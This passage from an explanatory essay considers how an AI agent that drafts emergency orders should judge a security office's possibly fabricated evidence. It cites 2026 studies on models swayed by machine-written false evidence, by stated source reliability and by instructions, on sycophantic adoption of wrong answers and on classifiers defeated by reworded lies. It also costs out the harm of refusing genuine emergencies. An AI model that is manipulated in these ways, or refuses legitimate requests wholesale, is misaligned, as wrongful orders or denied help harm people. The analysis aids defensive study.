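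In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such files. They had language models write supporting evidence for 4,800 false claims, then criticise and revise it until the obvious errors were gone. Seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The evidence raised the average rating by 93%. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.9 to 3.9. In 29% of cases, the models replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice. Newer models may be more sceptical. The models tested could not look anything up, but neither could an agent that had only the office's file.

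Adding documents doesn't help much if the office could have invented the whole file. Ten independent documents with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of nearly 10 million. But if the office would invent the entire file in 5% of false cases, the combined ratio can't exceed 20, however many documents the file contains.

The agent should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. Economic models of communication mostly assume either that people can lie freely or that they can only withhold information, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two extremes of a continuum. The office's package and the records outside it fall at different points on that continuum.

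| Evidence | What a dishonest office would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|
| A detailed, consistent file | Ask a language model for one |
| A signed memo or an entry in its own database | Use its own key or password |
| Videos from several strangers' phones | Generate matching views and find people to vouch for them |
| A fire service or hospital log | Recruit someone in another organisation |
| A business registration from six years ago | Alter the register and every copy of it |
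| A judge's visit to the square | Stage the violence |

A determined government could do any of these. But the later rows require more people, and each of them could refuse or talk.

### How models weigh what they read

A model that can do all of this arithmetic may still give a document too much weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models problems along with answers from a tool or another source, some of which were wrong. Bayes' rule gives a model's initial odds a weight of 1, but in arithmetic problems, nine models gave their initial odds weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, initial odds of 9 to 1 against violence in the square would shrink to about 2.4 to 1, and the office's letter would raise the chance of violence to 40% instead of 15%. In logic problems, models also adopted 93% to 100% of the answers that they had correctly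 rejected when asked only to check them. The agent should therefore record the result of each check and base the decision on that record.

A claim's apparent source also affects whether a model accepts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people and places. The models generally favoured government sources, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. This preference favours the security office before anyone has checked its claims. But showing the same social media user's table twice reversed the preference, although the repetition added no evidence. Listing two agreeing users above a single table didn't reverse it, so the models seem to have responded to repetition rather than the number of witnesses. The agent can remove duplicates before it reads the file.

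The evidence on whether models respond to a source's reliability is mixed. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, told 13 models that a real news outlet had given a figure, and measured how far each model changed its own estimate. The changes barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Asking the models to rate the outlet first helped a little. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that two small models moved towards a suggested answer even when told that its source was never right.

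Newer models seem to do better when the prompt states a source's reliability. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. This is sensible, but it lets whoever states the accuracy influence how much the model trusts the source. If the office writes that its informant "has been right 95% of the time", the agent should replace that figure with one from its own records or treat it as another claim.

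Frontier models can also treat an accusation from a source they distrust as evidence of innocence. In a preliminary experiment with the party game Werewolf, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) found that accusations from distrusted players made six such models less suspicious of the accused. This inference works in Werewolf, where the wolves want the others to eliminate innocent players. It would be a mistake with a merely careless office, whose accusations are close to worthless as evidence but don't show that R.M. is innocent.

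### Can the agent spot a lie?

The agent could also try to judge from the wording whether the analyst is lying. People's accuracy at this is often close to chance, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that expertise such as police work doesn't significantly improve it.

Software trained for the task does better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. More advanced language technology hadn't raised accuracy much. If a classifier is equally accurate on lies and truths, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. But about 42% of the studies they reviewed used tasks such as writing fake reviews, which are very different from intelligence memos, and only 12% had fully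 verifiable information about who was lying.

General language models are closer to the human level. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgments from four models and found an accuracy of about 54.5%, a ratio of 1.2. Giving the models academic writing on a theory of deception barely changed their accuracy but greatly changed how often they believed people. They judged 32% of statements truthful when given one theory and 88% when given another. An office that writes the agent's instructions could make it credulous in the same way, without changing the memo.

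These methods are also easy to defeat. In one experiment, a classifier recognised only 9% of lies after a language model had reworded them (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*).

### What false doubt costs

An agent that doubts everything will fail people in real emergencies. Shapira and colleagues found that it is hard to reduce undue trust without increasing undue doubt. When a user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. But Opus 5 adopted only 27% of the answers from sources the prompt described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. In half of the questions, the model's own answer had been wrong and the suggested one was right. Instructions to resist the user's opinions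 also made models less willing to accept corrections from good sources.

The net harm from doubting claims depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the office reports 100 emergencies a year and 60 are genuine. A wrongful order does 10 units of harm, refusing a genuine emergency does 5, and delaying help in a genuine emergency to check the claim does 0.5. The moderate check blocks 30 of the 40 false requests and 6 of the genuine ones. The suspicious check blocks 36 false requests but also 30 genuine ones.

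| Policy | Wrongful orders | Genuine emergencies refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every request | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Moderate check | 10 | 6 | 157 |
| Suspicious check | 4 | 30 | 205 |
| Refuse every request | 0 | 60 | 300 |

The suspicious check prevents six more wrongful orders than the moderate one, but refuses 24 more people or towns that needed help. It is better only if a wrongful order does more than 18 units of harm, which a mass detention could well do. A refusal may also do less than 5 units of harm if a human official can draft the order half an hour later.

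The agent can use the same harms to work out when it has enough evidence for a single order. It should act if the chance that the claim is true exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or 67%, so at 58% it should keep checking. A milder measure needs less evidence. If closing one street would deal with the violence just as well and would do only 2 units of harm if the claim were false, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29%, and the agent could draft that order straight away.

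### Reporting what the agent found

The agent shouldn't report "58%" to the office or a judge as though it had measured it. That figure depends on a guess that 10% of protests turn violent. If the share were 5%, the answer would be 40%, and if it were 20%, the answer would be 76%. The agent can report that range and explain the guess, but for most readers one of three words and a reason will be more useful.

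A claim is **confirmed** if an independent source supports it and would probably not have done so if the claim were false. It is **contradicted** if such a source, or the office's own figures, conflict with it. Any other claim is **unconfirmed**, and the agent should call it that even if it thinks the claim is likely. The agent shouldn't call a claim contradicted just because a search found nothing.

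| Claim | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People are throwing stones at police | Confirmed | Live video shows it, and the ambulance service has treated two officers |
| The cells are full | Contradicted | The prison service has 400 free beds |
| R.M. belongs to the Northern Brigade | Unconfirmed | Every record of it comes from the office's database |
| R.M. will attack within days | Unconfirmed | The office won't let anyone read the informant's report |

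The reason matters most for unconfirmed claims, because the reader can use it to decide what to do next. If the agent had no search tool, someone else can look. If the hospital hasn't filed its records yet, the agent can check again in the morning. If two good sources disagree, someone may have to go to the square. If the office refused access, a judge can order it to hand over the report.

The agent should include the result in both its reply to the office and any order it drafts. Otherwise the police officer who arrives at R.M.'s door will read that R.M. "is planning an attack" and may reasonably assume that someone has checked the claim.
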